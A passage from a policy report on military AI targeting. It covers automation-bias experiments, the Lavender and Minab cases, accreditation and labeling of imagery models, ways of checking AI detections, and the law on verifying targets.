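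Kahn and colleagues describe the 45% as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias. The figure is probably too high because, judging by the totals, it seems to include cadets whose first answer already matched the correct advice and who had no reason to switch. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. If they did as well in the timed rounds, about 199 of the 258 correct recommendations matched their first answer and only about 59 could have corrected a mistake. Cadets switched in about 29 of those 59 rounds, so they rejected about 30 useful corrections, or roughly half. With 30 cases of aversion and 20 of automation bias, the gap is much smaller than the published one.

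The civilians got only 52% of the practice rounds right, little better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this difference. Background in AI did not predict who made errors either, so the experiment can't show which part of the cadets' selection or education made them more careful. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training was the cause.

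Cadets switched more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when it was still in training (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them. Neither factor had much effect on the civilians' responses. Cadets were also more skeptical of AI in general. More of them disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than people, while civilians leaned the other way.

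The experiment is a weak guide to how people behave in a targeting cell in wartime. The participants were students, and fewer than half of those invited took part, for a bonus of 0.1% of their course points. They typically finished in 12 minutes, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Errors of omission were impossible because participants could reconsider only after receiving advice. The samples were collected three years apart, and ChatGPT became popular in between, which may have changed how much people trust AI. The advice was wrong about half the time, so participants could not get used to a system that was nearly always right.

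### Beginners, experts and serving personnel

The civilians came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which a journal published in 2024. Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for those with some background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the rise to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI but may not yet know its limits.

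These rates include people who switched to a correct answer, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more bias. The 16% is less certain than the other figures because few participants knew much about AI. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The West Point cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the scale, which would put them past the peak.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) came closer to real targeting. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI system that a military uses to select targets. They ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if many civilians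 might die. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but he notes that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The experiment compared trust in software with trust in people. People can trust software less than a human analyst and still approve too many bad targets from both. When participants received more detailed information, the gap in trust disappeared. The researchers see this as a benefit of systems that explain their output, but being more willing to approve a recommendation helps only if the recommendation is right.

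Evidence on serving American officers is mostly about their opinions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges about using AI for strategic decisions. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that US service members had doubts about teaming up with machines in a war against a major power. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, how effective it seemed and how closely regulators oversaw it. An officer who expresses such doubts in a survey may still accept alerts without much thought at the end of a 12-hour shift.

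### Why a more accurate system can be harder to check

A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. A reviewer who has to reject one alert in three keeps looking closely, but the same person learns from 500 correct alerts in a row that looking closely makes no difference.

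In Wolfe's picture-search experiment, volunteers missed 7% of the tools when tools were common and 30% when they were rare. If reviewers missed a system's errors at the same rates, they would miss 35 errors when 500 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, and 3 when only 10 were wrong. Each error in the better system is about four times as likely to be missed, but far fewer are missed in total.

A command can lose that benefit by changing how it uses the system. If it processes ten times as many targets because the software has become more accurate, 30 errors get through, almost as many as before. If it removes the reviewers, all 100 errors get through.

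Once developers have fixed the obvious errors, such as labeling clouds as school buses, those that remain may also be harder for a person to recognize. A good decoy, or a former barracks that now houses a school, can fool the analyst as well as the model.

People similarly stop heeding warnings they see routinely. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation-therapy machine that often stopped with an unexplained error message and asked the operator to press P to proceed. Operators did so dozens or even hundreds of times a day, and one unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses by restarting the machine several times. The reported warnings about old records on Iran before the Minab strike may have been just as easy to dismiss if they appeared on nearly every target.

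Medical research suggests that bad AI advice can harm people's performance more than good advice improves it. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, published in AI Frontiers, reports that in tests, AI assistance made healthcare workers perform slightly better in some situations and much worse in others. Experts often struggled to recognize the AI's mistakes and recover from them. Imagery analysts do different work from clinicians, but they also have to spot wrong answers that look plausible.

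### Do analysts lose their skills?

Senior officers worry that people who rely on AI will become worse at judging its output. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on modernizing its forces, says users must remain able to critique what AI shows them. The article found little sign that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI affects its own users.

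Much of the cited research is about how people behave while using AI. A Wharton study found that users of language models spent less and less time checking the results and sometimes relied on answers they knew were wrong. Morteza Dehghani, who helped write an Air Force Research Laboratory paper, fears that the models' step-by-step style will discourage experienced analysts from following the hunches that uncover rare exceptions. These are reasons to expect people to lose skill, but measuring that loss requires testing them after the AI is taken away.

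A 2025 study of Polish doctors came close to doing that. Before their clinics introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients. Afterward, when they worked without AI, the figure was 22%. Other things may also have changed, such as the mix of patients. Still, these doctors were experienced at searching images for small abnormalities, which resembles the work of an imagery analyst.

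People who rely on automation may be less able to take over in a rare emergency. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 switched off over the Atlantic after the aircraft's speed readings became inconsistent. The crew stalled the plane and didn't recover, and 228 people died. Kahn and colleagues (2024) cite concerns that automation had eroded pilots' skills, although a confusing burst of alarms also made it hard for the crew to see what was wrong.

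No public study has measured such a loss among imagery analysts. Many of the NGA's most experienced analysts learned by searching images that no model had marked. Recruits who always start from a model's detections will get less of that practice, and the agency may not notice the difference until the older analysts retire. But software could also improve analysts' judgment by freeing the time they once spent gathering data.

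Some writers also worry that soldiers who leave hard moral choices to software will get worse at making them. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices on the battlefield?* discusses this as "moral deskilling", a term from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Researchers would find such a decline much harder to measure than a missed launcher.

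### How much time is there to check a target?

US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. According to the Arms Control Association, the White House later counted more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House warned that approving a target could become "a mere formality".

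Those intervals don't show how long anyone spent on a target, because many people can check different targets at once. The table shows the staff needed under two assumptions about the time each check takes.

| | Targets a day | Time per target | Person-hours a day | Analysts on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 1,000 | 20 minutes | 333 | 42 |
| Average over 38 days | 342 | 20 minutes | 114 | 14 |
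| Average over 38 days | 342 | 5 hours | 1,710 | 214 |

A large headquarters could find 42 analysts for a day, but senior officers' time is more limited. A single commander who personally approved all of the first day's targets would have had 86 seconds for each, working 24 hours without sleep, and would have had to rely on checks by lower-ranking staff.

Staff had also prepared many of the first day's targets before the war. If they spread 20-minute checks over the previous month, they needed only about 11 person-hours a day. But a check can't catch anything that changes afterward, and Minab showed the danger of relying on old files.

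The pressure may grow later in a war. A former senior military official told Washington Technology that after about two weeks a force has worked through much of its target list and commanders start demanding new targets. A new target has no file that earlier analysts have reviewed, so 20 minutes may be far too short. If each new target takes five hours, the work requires more than 200 analysts a day.

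AI adds to this load because it can propose targets faster than people can check them. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. If each target takes 20 minutes to check, the work grows from 33 hours a year to almost 17 hours a day. A force that buys the software without adding reviewers has to leave some targets unused or check them less carefully.

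### The dispute over Lavender

Israel's Lavender system is the best-known case of hurried review. In 2024 six Israeli intelligence officers described it to the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, which shared their accounts with The Guardian. They said Lavender had at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and felt he had "zero added-value as a human". According to +972, officers mainly used that time to check that the target was male.

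The army reportedly approved wider use of Lavender after finding that a sample of its list was 90% accurate. If that rate held for all 37,000 names on the list, about 3,700 were wrong. Checking that a target is male would catch very few of these errors, because most of the people wrongly listed would also be men.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It denies using AI to identify terrorists and describes Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources. It also says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they say the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

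The officers' accounts are firsthand but anonymous, and the military's statement describes its rules rather than what officers did. Twenty seconds might have been the whole review or only a last look after other people had examined the file. The accounts give good reason to believe that some reviews were very short, but they don't show how many. Records of when officers opened and approved each file could show how long the reviews took, but Israel hasn't released any.

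The number of targets alone doesn't explain such short checks. At 20 seconds each, 60 targets take 20 minutes. An officer could have spent five minutes on each and finished in five hours. Another source said that a junior militant wasn't worth more staff time and that the army was willing to accept the software's errors. If so, the officers may have understood the risk and followed a policy that accepted it.

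That would also help reconcile the reports about Lavender with the Israeli experiment. The participants in the experiment decided for themselves whether to approve a strike, whereas the officers who used Lavender were under wartime pressure to produce more targets, and their commanders had already decided how much error to accept.

### Bias or orders?

Automation bias is a mistake in one person's judgment. An army whose members don't have this bias can still rely too much on a machine's output if its procedures require them to accept it or leave them no time to question it. Kahn and colleagues make this distinction and suggest that experiments with whole teams could test it. Their own experiment could not test it because no cadet had a superior waiting for an answer.

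The Patriot and Aegis systems show how much procedures matter. Both can identify and engage threats automatically. The Army made this the default for Patriot, while the Navy had several Aegis sailors work on identifying each track and warned them in training manuals that parts of the equipment could fail. A disaster occurred under each approach, so a rule that favors either the machine or people is not enough.

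Some orders push people to use AI without telling them to believe it. One Pentagon official refused to look at work that staff hadn't run through AI, though staff could still reject its answer. But if an officer has to explain every rejected recommendation but no accepted ones, accepting becomes easier, even for someone who distrusts the software.

A command can't tell these causes apart by counting approvals, because an officer who trusts the AI too much and one who is obeying orders may approve the same targets. It would have to find out whether people had time to check, what they looked at, and what happened to those who said no. Better training might help people who had time to check and didn't, but if they had only 20 seconds because their commander decided that was enough, the commander has to change the rule.

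## Which checks can catch errors before a commander relies on them?

The most useful checks compare AI output with evidence that doesn't share its mistakes. That evidence may be labeled images from the place where the model will be used, data from a different kind of sensor, or a second record of what a building is for. Accreditation and product labels describe how people and software made a product, but not how likely it is to be right. Experiments, mostly in medicine and aviation, support some of these checks and show that others do less than their designers hoped. Nearly all the checks take time, which matters more for a launcher about to drive away than for a building.

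### Testing on the right images

Suppose the launcher detector was trained on desert images, but the base lies among wooded hills. Developers can test it on labeled images of similar hills, taken by the satellites the unit will use, and count its errors. Such a test catches distribution shift early. A trial on Philippine images could have revealed the Maven models' fall from 70% to 30% before anyone relied on them there.

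A good test result is stronger evidence when the test includes more launchers. A model that finds 90% of launchers on average has a 0.9ⁿ chance of finding all *n* in a test. For 29 launchers that chance is just under 5%, so finding all 29 is fair evidence that the model's recall, the share of launchers it finds, is at least 90%. Equally strong evidence that recall is at least 99% requires finding all the launchers in a test of 299. Developers also need separate results for each set of conditions. Optical and radar images, summer and winter, and open and wooded ground make eight combinations, so testing for 90% recall in each would take 232 launchers, at 29 per combination.

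Few forces have enough images of a new enemy launcher to measure how often a detector misses it. False alarms are easier to measure, because developers can run the detector over similar country known to have no launchers and count every detection as an error. Neither test covers decoys that the enemy builds later, or labels that are wrong in the same way in the training and test images. Testing can take days or weeks, but it doesn't delay an operation if developers do it in peacetime.

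### What accreditation covers

In 2024 the NGA started a pilot program, Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM). In DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024), Whitworth explains the program by saying that correct identification determines whether the United States is right or has to make "some sort of an apology on behalf of our nation". The agency hoped the pilot would lead to common standards across the Pentagon.

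Accreditation assesses how soundly a program develops and tests its models, according to NGA (2024). Assessors might ask, for example, whether developers kept test images separate from training images and recorded which regions the images covered. The announcement sets no minimum accuracy. Other descriptions of accreditation are broader. Whitworth said the agency would evaluate models by their maturity and was addressing "just the quality of the model", according to Federal News Network (2024). SpaceNews described the pilot as an effort to write guidelines for evaluating models' performance and accuracy.

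Under NGA's definition, a good method can produce a poor model. If a careful team measures its detector's recall in woodland at 60%, accreditation gives a commander reason to believe that figure, but the detector still misses four in ten launchers there. Even if assessors also measure accuracy, their result applies to the images they used.

Accrediting the method does have the practical advantage that a team can then issue a new version of its model after a short test on local images. Developers retrained Maven's models overnight for Ukraine, and the NGA's field system can produce a new model in hours, which is too fast for assessors to examine every version from scratch.

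In spring 2026 the NGA invited companies to a 90-day accreditation campaign for computer vision models, due to end on 21 July, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). SpaceNews reported that accredited models count as vetted for operational use, which could help their makers win contracts. The makers therefore have a commercial reason to present accreditation as proof of accuracy, and a busy buyer may believe them.

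The American College of Radiology will examine how medical facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with 10 pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). A military equivalent would examine the command that uses a detector as well as the company that built it.

A British proposal combines the two approaches. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study of how analysts should present intelligence that relies on AI. It recommends minimum requirements for robustness, security, transparency and a record of known bias. Each organization would then test whether a system suits its own problem, and a central program would accredit the organization's testing method. For the launcher detector, the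 people who know which hills it will search would test whether it works there.

### Having people check detections

Once a model is in service, analysts can reject its obvious mistakes, such as a cloud labeled as a bus. They are less likely to catch a good decoy, and they can't find launchers the model missed by reviewing only the boxes it drew. At 30 seconds per alert, reviewing the alerts in the earlier example took between half an hour and 42 hours, depending on the confidence threshold.

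A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first isn't an independent check. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced, who chose correctly 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, did so only 45% of the time when it was wrong. The study had no group working without suggestions, so it doesn't show how much the wrong suggestions reduced accuracy.

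A second analyst who can't see the first one's answer would help catch errors. If each accepts one false launcher in five and their mistakes are unrelated, both would accept only one in 25. The actual rate would be higher, since a good decoy can fool both analysts for the same reason. The second review also doubles the staff time.

Commands can also measure how well reviewers catch errors. At airports, X-ray software sometimes inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. An intelligence unit could mix images of known fuel trucks, labeled as launchers, into the review queue and count how many its analysts reject. This would also keep errors common enough that analysts keep looking for them. The software would have to keep the test items off the live map.

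### Sources that don't share an error

Checking a detection against a second source can remove most false alarms, if the second source can be right when the first is wrong. Radar is a good check on an optical detection because a wooden decoy launcher reflects radio waves differently from a steel one. A second optical model trained on the same labels is a poor check because it is likely to make the same mistakes, and another unit's report that only repeats the detection adds no evidence.

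An analyst has to trace each report to its origin before counting it as separate evidence. *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, requires numbered endnotes for the sources behind each judgment. Two endnotes can still lead to the same satellite image. Software could catch this if it gave every detection a permanent number and kept that number in each copy.

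Hughes and colleagues interviewed British officials and ran a tabletop exercise with senior officials. The officials were more willing to trust AI-based intelligence when non-AI sources supported it, and had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than to explain their causes. Those instincts are sensible, but the study measured trust and did not test whether corroborated reports were right more often.

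A well-equipped decoy can deceive several sensors at once. At a 2026 conference session on navigating without GPS, Damien Tyrrell of the drone company Shield AI argued that false data is worse than no data when a system relies on it, according to SpaceWatch.Global. The same applies when three sensors register a decoy as real, because their agreement makes the officer more confident in the mistake.

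Adding more sensors doesn't help establish what a building is used for. At Minab, only observing how people used the site, or checking a separate record of it, could show that it was a school.

How long a check takes depends on which sensors are nearby. A drone already overhead can check a launcher in minutes, but the next suitable satellite may not pass for hours.

### Warnings about old or conflicting records

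Software can flag a record that has gone too long without a check. The US standard for written intelligence, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), lists "age and continued currency" among the factors that affect a source's quality. The right time limit depends on how quickly the facts change, since a launcher's recorded position may be wrong within the hour but a building's recorded use may stay correct for years.

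A warning about a record's age appears on every old record, so staff learn little from any one warning. A warning that two records conflict, for example because a public listing shows a school at the site, identifies a particular site. But it fails when there is no second record or when both records come from the same outdated source.

Doctors' experience suggests that staff will click past most ordinary warnings. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts didn't matter for the patient, so some overrides were right.

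Blocking the action works better but can cause delays. In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested an alert that almost completely prevented doctors from combining the blood thinner warfarin with a certain antibiotic. Doctors dropped the order in 57% of cases, compared with 14% under the usual procedure. The researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients.

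For targeting, this is a reason to block the few strikes where records conflict and only warn staff where a record is merely old. The system should record who lifts a block and why. If every old record blocked a strike, commanders under pressure would probably order staff to bypass the system, as officials reportedly did with the warnings before Minab.

### Measuring accuracy after deployment

A detector that passed its tests can get worse when the season changes or the enemy repaints its vehicles. To notice this, a unit can compare a random sample of each day's detections with better evidence, such as drone video of the same spot. If 80% of all detections are correct, a sample of 100 will usually give a result between 72% and 88%. A fall to 60% would therefore show up within a day, but a fall to 75% would take about 1,000 checks to establish. At one minute each, 100 checks take an hour and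 40 minutes.

The sample has to be random. If a unit counts only the detections that analysts reject, the model will appear to make no errors when an analyst accepts everything.

Misses are much harder to monitor. In the earlier example, the model overlooked 10 launchers in a million image tiles, so an analyst searching at random would need to look at about 90,000 tiles, on average, to find one. Running the detector over friendly bases, where the unit knows how many vehicles are parked, takes less work. This measures recall on friendly vehicles in friendly surroundings, so it may overstate how well the model finds enemy vehicles, but a sudden drop would still be a warning.

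NGA aims to give its models more feedback from analysts. That feedback improves the next version, but to protect a commander using the current one, someone must also have the authority to restrict it when its accuracy falls, as operators in the XVIII Airborne Corps did when they switched algorithms off.

### The "machine-generated GEOINT" label

A commander reading a report usually can't see what checks it went through. A label can show some of them, depending on how detailed it is. A note under the foreword to *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), an Army War College monograph, discloses that the text "was created with AI assistance", but readers can't tell from this whether software corrected the spelling or drafted the argument.

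The NGA's label is more precise because its matrix separates machine analysis of an image from machine distribution of the product. Software fills in the label for each product, according to Breaking Defense. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president to have this information so that they could "possibly ask additional questions". The agency hasn't released the template.

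Such a label shows a commander that nobody looked at the image. But two automatic reports would have the same entry in the matrix Whitworth described even if one came from a detector with 95% precision and the other from one with 30%. A detection without the label hasn't necessarily been reviewed carefully, since an analyst may have approved it in two seconds. The label can also get lost when staff copy a detection to a map or when a language model summarizes it.

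Written analysis has to meet a more demanding standard, which ODNI approved again in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*.

| | NGA label, as publicly described | US analytic standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what did the work | Separates machine analysis from machine distribution | Products should identify sources and methods |
| Age of the information | Not mentioned | One of the factors in describing a source |
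| Probability of being right | Not mentioned | Seven bands, from 1–5% to 95–99% |
| Strength of the evidence | Not mentioned | Analysts explain their confidence and its basis |
| Other explanations | Not mentioned | Analysts assess plausible alternatives |

The standard predates most of these AI tools and has no specific rule for model output. The intelligence agencies received a separate directive on AI in January 2025, according to FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*.

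### Two meanings of confidence

ODNI's standard separates how likely something is from how good the evidence is. "Likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. Analysts who also give a confidence level, such as "moderate confidence", must put it in a separate sentence. A report on the base might read, "The object is likely a launcher. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because radar and optical images agree, but the optical image is two days old."

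A model's "confidence score" is an estimate of likelihood. If the model is well calibrated, a score of 0.9 means "very likely". How much confidence to place in that estimate depends on matters outside the score, such as whether anyone has tested the model in the terrain where it is being used.

If a model gives an object a score of 0.97 in a region where nobody has tested the model, the analyst should lower the probability rather than write "almost certainly a launcher" and add "low confidence". NIU (2024), the US government's National Intelligence University, uses a similar pairing as an example of nonsense, because weak evidence can't support near-certainty.

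The university's paper, which used information up to April 2019, found that this part of the standard worked badly. Agencies agreed on three confidence levels but not on the criteria for them. Senior readers were confused, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. Using the same levels for AI products would cause the same confusion.

Readers also often misinterpret probability words, but printing the numerical range beside each word is an easy way to reduce these errors. In 2019 Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested ODNI's terms on 924 people. Readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time when they saw only the words, and 66% when the range appeared in brackets beside each one, as in "very likely (80–95%)". Putting the ranges in a separate table that readers could click on made little difference.

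### Do labels change what readers do?

A good label would make readers doubt wrong output more than correct output. Experiments with the public give little evidence that just labeling output as AI-generated does this. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported tests with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, who rated headlines as less accurate when they were labeled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false. A commander who reacted this way would dismiss correct reports of launchers along with false reports based on fuel trucks.

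Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford University found no such effect when they showed 1,601 Americans policy arguments written by AI. Nearly all the participants who received an authorship label believed it, but the label did not significantly affect how far the arguments changed their views. One possible explanation is that readers could judge an argument by its reasons, while a headline offers little to judge except its source. Like a headline, a detection marked on a map without explanation gives a commander little else to judge.

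The West Point cadets responded more to whether an adviser was described as extensively tested than to whether it was described as an AI, although the researchers had assigned both descriptions at random. The word "accredited" might likewise lead officers to trust a model more than they should. A label with a measured result, such as "70% of detections correct in similar terrain, last checked in March", would better help officers decide what to check. Researchers would need to test whether officers use such a label.

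### Asking for a person's judgment first

Another check is to hide the model's answer until the analyst has given one. For example, an analyst records "fuel truck", then sees that the model's label is "launcher", and the disagreement prompts a closer look. This catches errors that a person can recognize unaided, but not those caused by a decoy that fools both the analyst and the model.

In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard University tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting AI advice. The 199 participants did a task about healthier meals. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing the AI's explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that relies on user satisfaction may remove them.

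A 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues came closer to imagery analysis. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Answering first didn't lengthen the task.

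The method may therefore replace some over-reliance on the AI (automation bias) with undue distrust of it (algorithm aversion). It suits the last review before a strike, when accepting a false identification of a launcher can kill civilians. It is less suited to the first search of a million tiles, because people can't give an answer for each one.

### Showing uncertainty on the screen

Officers can decide what to check only if the display shows what is doubtful. For a launcher, the display could show the second most likely type, the age of the image and any missing sensor. For the muddy field, it could show a 30% chance of getting stuck instead of a green patch.

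A 2006 experiment with pilots supports this. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter had 30 flight instructors use a simulated system that warned of ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the system's confidence change during the flight had fewer stalls caused by ice than those who knew only its overall reliability. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

Knowing when to trust a model doesn't always lead to better decisions. In a 2020 study by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues at IBM, confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model that predicted incomes, but their final answers were no more accurate because they had too little knowledge beyond what was already in the model. An imagery analyst who recognizes fuel trucks has more knowledge to add to a model's output.

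All this depends on accurate scores. The Air Force program put its success rate at 90% when the real rate was about 25%, so displaying that score clearly would have misled officers more than displaying none. The question is newer for language models. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025), a report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, examines how the models' statements of uncertainty could help analysts trust them to the right degree.

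Hughes and colleagues found that senior readers' technical knowledge varied greatly. They recommend a main report that anyone can follow, with performance figures available on request and an optional expert briefing just before a high-stakes decision.

### Training people to expect errors

In spring 2024, the NGA piloted a course for people who build or use its AI. The course asks participants to sign a pledge to act responsibly, but signing a pledge does not test whether they can spot a false launcher. *Want to join NGA?* (Novelly, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the agency wanted recruits to have AI skills and was giving current staff new training.

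Practice with a system's failures appears to help more than warnings alone. In a 2008 experiment, Elin Bahner and colleagues trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated plant with an automated adviser. Those who received faulty advice during training checked later advice more thoroughly, but not thoroughly enough to remove the risk. A unit could likewise show analysts the mistakes its own detector makes in the terrain where they will work.

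Reviewers also need the experience to recognize a launcher or an unusual vehicle, and no interface can make up for a shortage of people who have it. SpaceWatch.Global reported that John Wilson of the University of Southern California asked at the 2026 GEOINT conference how junior analysts would become senior ones if AI reduced the number of junior jobs.

### Advice for commanders

In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends that commanders decide when, where and for what purpose staff may use a system, and be ready to change its settings. For example, a commander might allow the launcher detector in open desert but require extra evidence in a town. CSET also recommends that operators train on the system's limits, that those involved in lethal operations pass an exam, and that units renew their certification regularly.

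CSET also recommends that each unit have a Responsible AI officer and record system flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already record accidents. The officer matters as much as the record, because a note like the one an analyst reportedly made about Minab in 2019 is useless until someone gets it into the right database.

These measures work best for output that staff can check against observations. Pfaff points out that an operator can look at the sensor data to see whether a detected tank is a tank, but can't know in advance whether a plan will work. Even the outcome may not show whether the plan was good, because the best available plan can fail and one based on a false pattern can succeed. The problem is older than AI. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few models of tactics or operations, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated.

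When there is no right answer to check a plan against, staff tend to trust one that matches their experience, which can reinforce their biases. Pfaff therefore proposes judging the people and software as one system, by three measures. Representational fit is whether the system makes the situation easier to understand, inferential fit is whether it helps staff form plausible explanations, and adaptive fit is whether decisions improve with feedback.

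These are reasonable goals, but a staff could find a wrong explanation clear and plausible. A practical test would give two staffs the same exercise, let only one use the software, and have judges who don't know which staff used it compare their decisions.

### Do checks waste the speed that AI provides?

Armed forces bought these systems to act faster, and every check uses up some of the time saved. The British think tank RUSI argues that too many people still do military tasks that technology can do better and faster. Hughes and colleagues add that refusing to use AI can also cause errors, because analysts may miss patterns in data they have no time to read.

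Staff can estimate what they lose by waiting for a check. Suppose a detector reports 100 launchers and 80 are real. A 20-minute review catches 15 of the 20 false ones and rejects no real ones, but eight real launchers drive away while staff wait.

| | Real launchers hit | Other objects hit |
|---|---|---|
| Attack at once | 80 | 20 |
| Review for 20 minutes | 72 | 5 |

The review prevents 15 wrongful attacks but lets eight launchers escape. It is worthwhile if a wrongful attack does more than about half as much harm as an escape. A commander facing a missile attack might reasonably decline the review if a mistake would hit empty trucks in a desert, but should accept it near houses.

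A fixed building will still be there in 20 minutes. The objection that checks take too long is therefore weak for targets like the one at Minab, unless the attack depends on surprise or on people who may leave.

Whitworth's categories for human double-checking (targeting, warning and safety of navigation) are too broad to base such rules on. A command could base the rules on how much harm an error would cause and how much time is available.

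| Use of the output | Suitable check |
|---|---|
| Counting vehicles for a routine report | Review a random sample each day |
| Choosing a road for supply trucks | Show the date and uncertainty, and send a scout if the route matters |
| Warning of an incoming missile | Alert at once, then look for confirmation from another sensor |
| Striking a mobile launcher | Independent source and a quick human judgment before the model's label appears |
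| Striking a fixed building | Full review of its current use, with a block if records conflict |

Output produced for one use can later be put to another that needs a stricter check. A vehicle count that nobody reviewed may be good enough for a routine report, but an officer can later open one of the detections in that count in the Maven Smart System (MSS) and nominate it as a target. The software should therefore require the stricter check when an officer nominates a target, and the detection's record should show which checks people have already made.

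## Which laws and policies require reliability, and do they bind?

The law of armed conflict requires every armed force to do everything feasible to verify a target before attacking it. It sets no minimum accuracy for the software that helps find the target, and neither does any published US rule. Most texts specifically about military AI are policies or declarations, which the governments that wrote them can waive or change. In 2026 the Pentagon moved to loosen its policies and cut off a supplier that had tried to restrict by contract how its model could be used.

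### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires attack planners to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Under Article 52, a building normally used as a school counts as civilian in case of doubt. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Just Security explains that these duties also exist in customary law, which binds states that haven't joined the treaty.

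Neither article mentions AI or error rates. An officer may act on a spy's report, or on a detection from a model that is right 70% of the time, after doing what is feasible to check it. When Britain ratified the protocol, it defined "feasible" as what is practicable in all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. For a mobile launcher, that may mean taking a quick look and checking with one more sensor, while much more checking is feasible for a building that has stood for decades.

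The school in Minab was such a building. Just Security finds it hard to reconcile a strike based on years-old data with the duty, because unclassified satellite images showed the building's civilian use. Comparing all of the first day's targets with public listings would have taken analysts only about 17 hours, by the earlier estimate, which supports that view. Lawyers consider time pressure when they judge what was feasible, but the United States and Israel chose the day the war began.

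A government lawyer could answer that the law leaves commanders some choice about how to use their analysts. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took that view in 2000, when it reviewed the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It wrote that commanders must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate intelligence on targets, but it advised against a criminal investigation because others had given the aircrew the wrong target and another agency had given senior leaders wrong information. Central Command's officers could likewise argue that they received wrong information from the Defense Intelligence Agency's record on Minab.

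### When a failure to verify becomes a crime

Just Security treats the attack on the school and the failure to verify the target as two separate possible violations. The US position on the attack itself is that a reasonable belief, held in good faith, makes it lawful. A war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, and Just Security concludes that an outdated record falls well short of that. It considers a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law more realistic, because negligence is enough to prove it. That charge applies only to people in uniform, so a civilian analyst who left a record uncorrected could not face it.

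The researcher Marta Bo takes a harsher view in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). Bo argues that gross failures to verify a target can serve as evidence of intent or recklessness, and that the planners at Minab could hardly deny accepting the risk. Neither analysis considers later reports that officials bypassed warnings about old data. Those reports strengthen Bo's argument, although a warning that many Iranian records were out of date is weaker evidence of recklessness than a warning about the school building would be.

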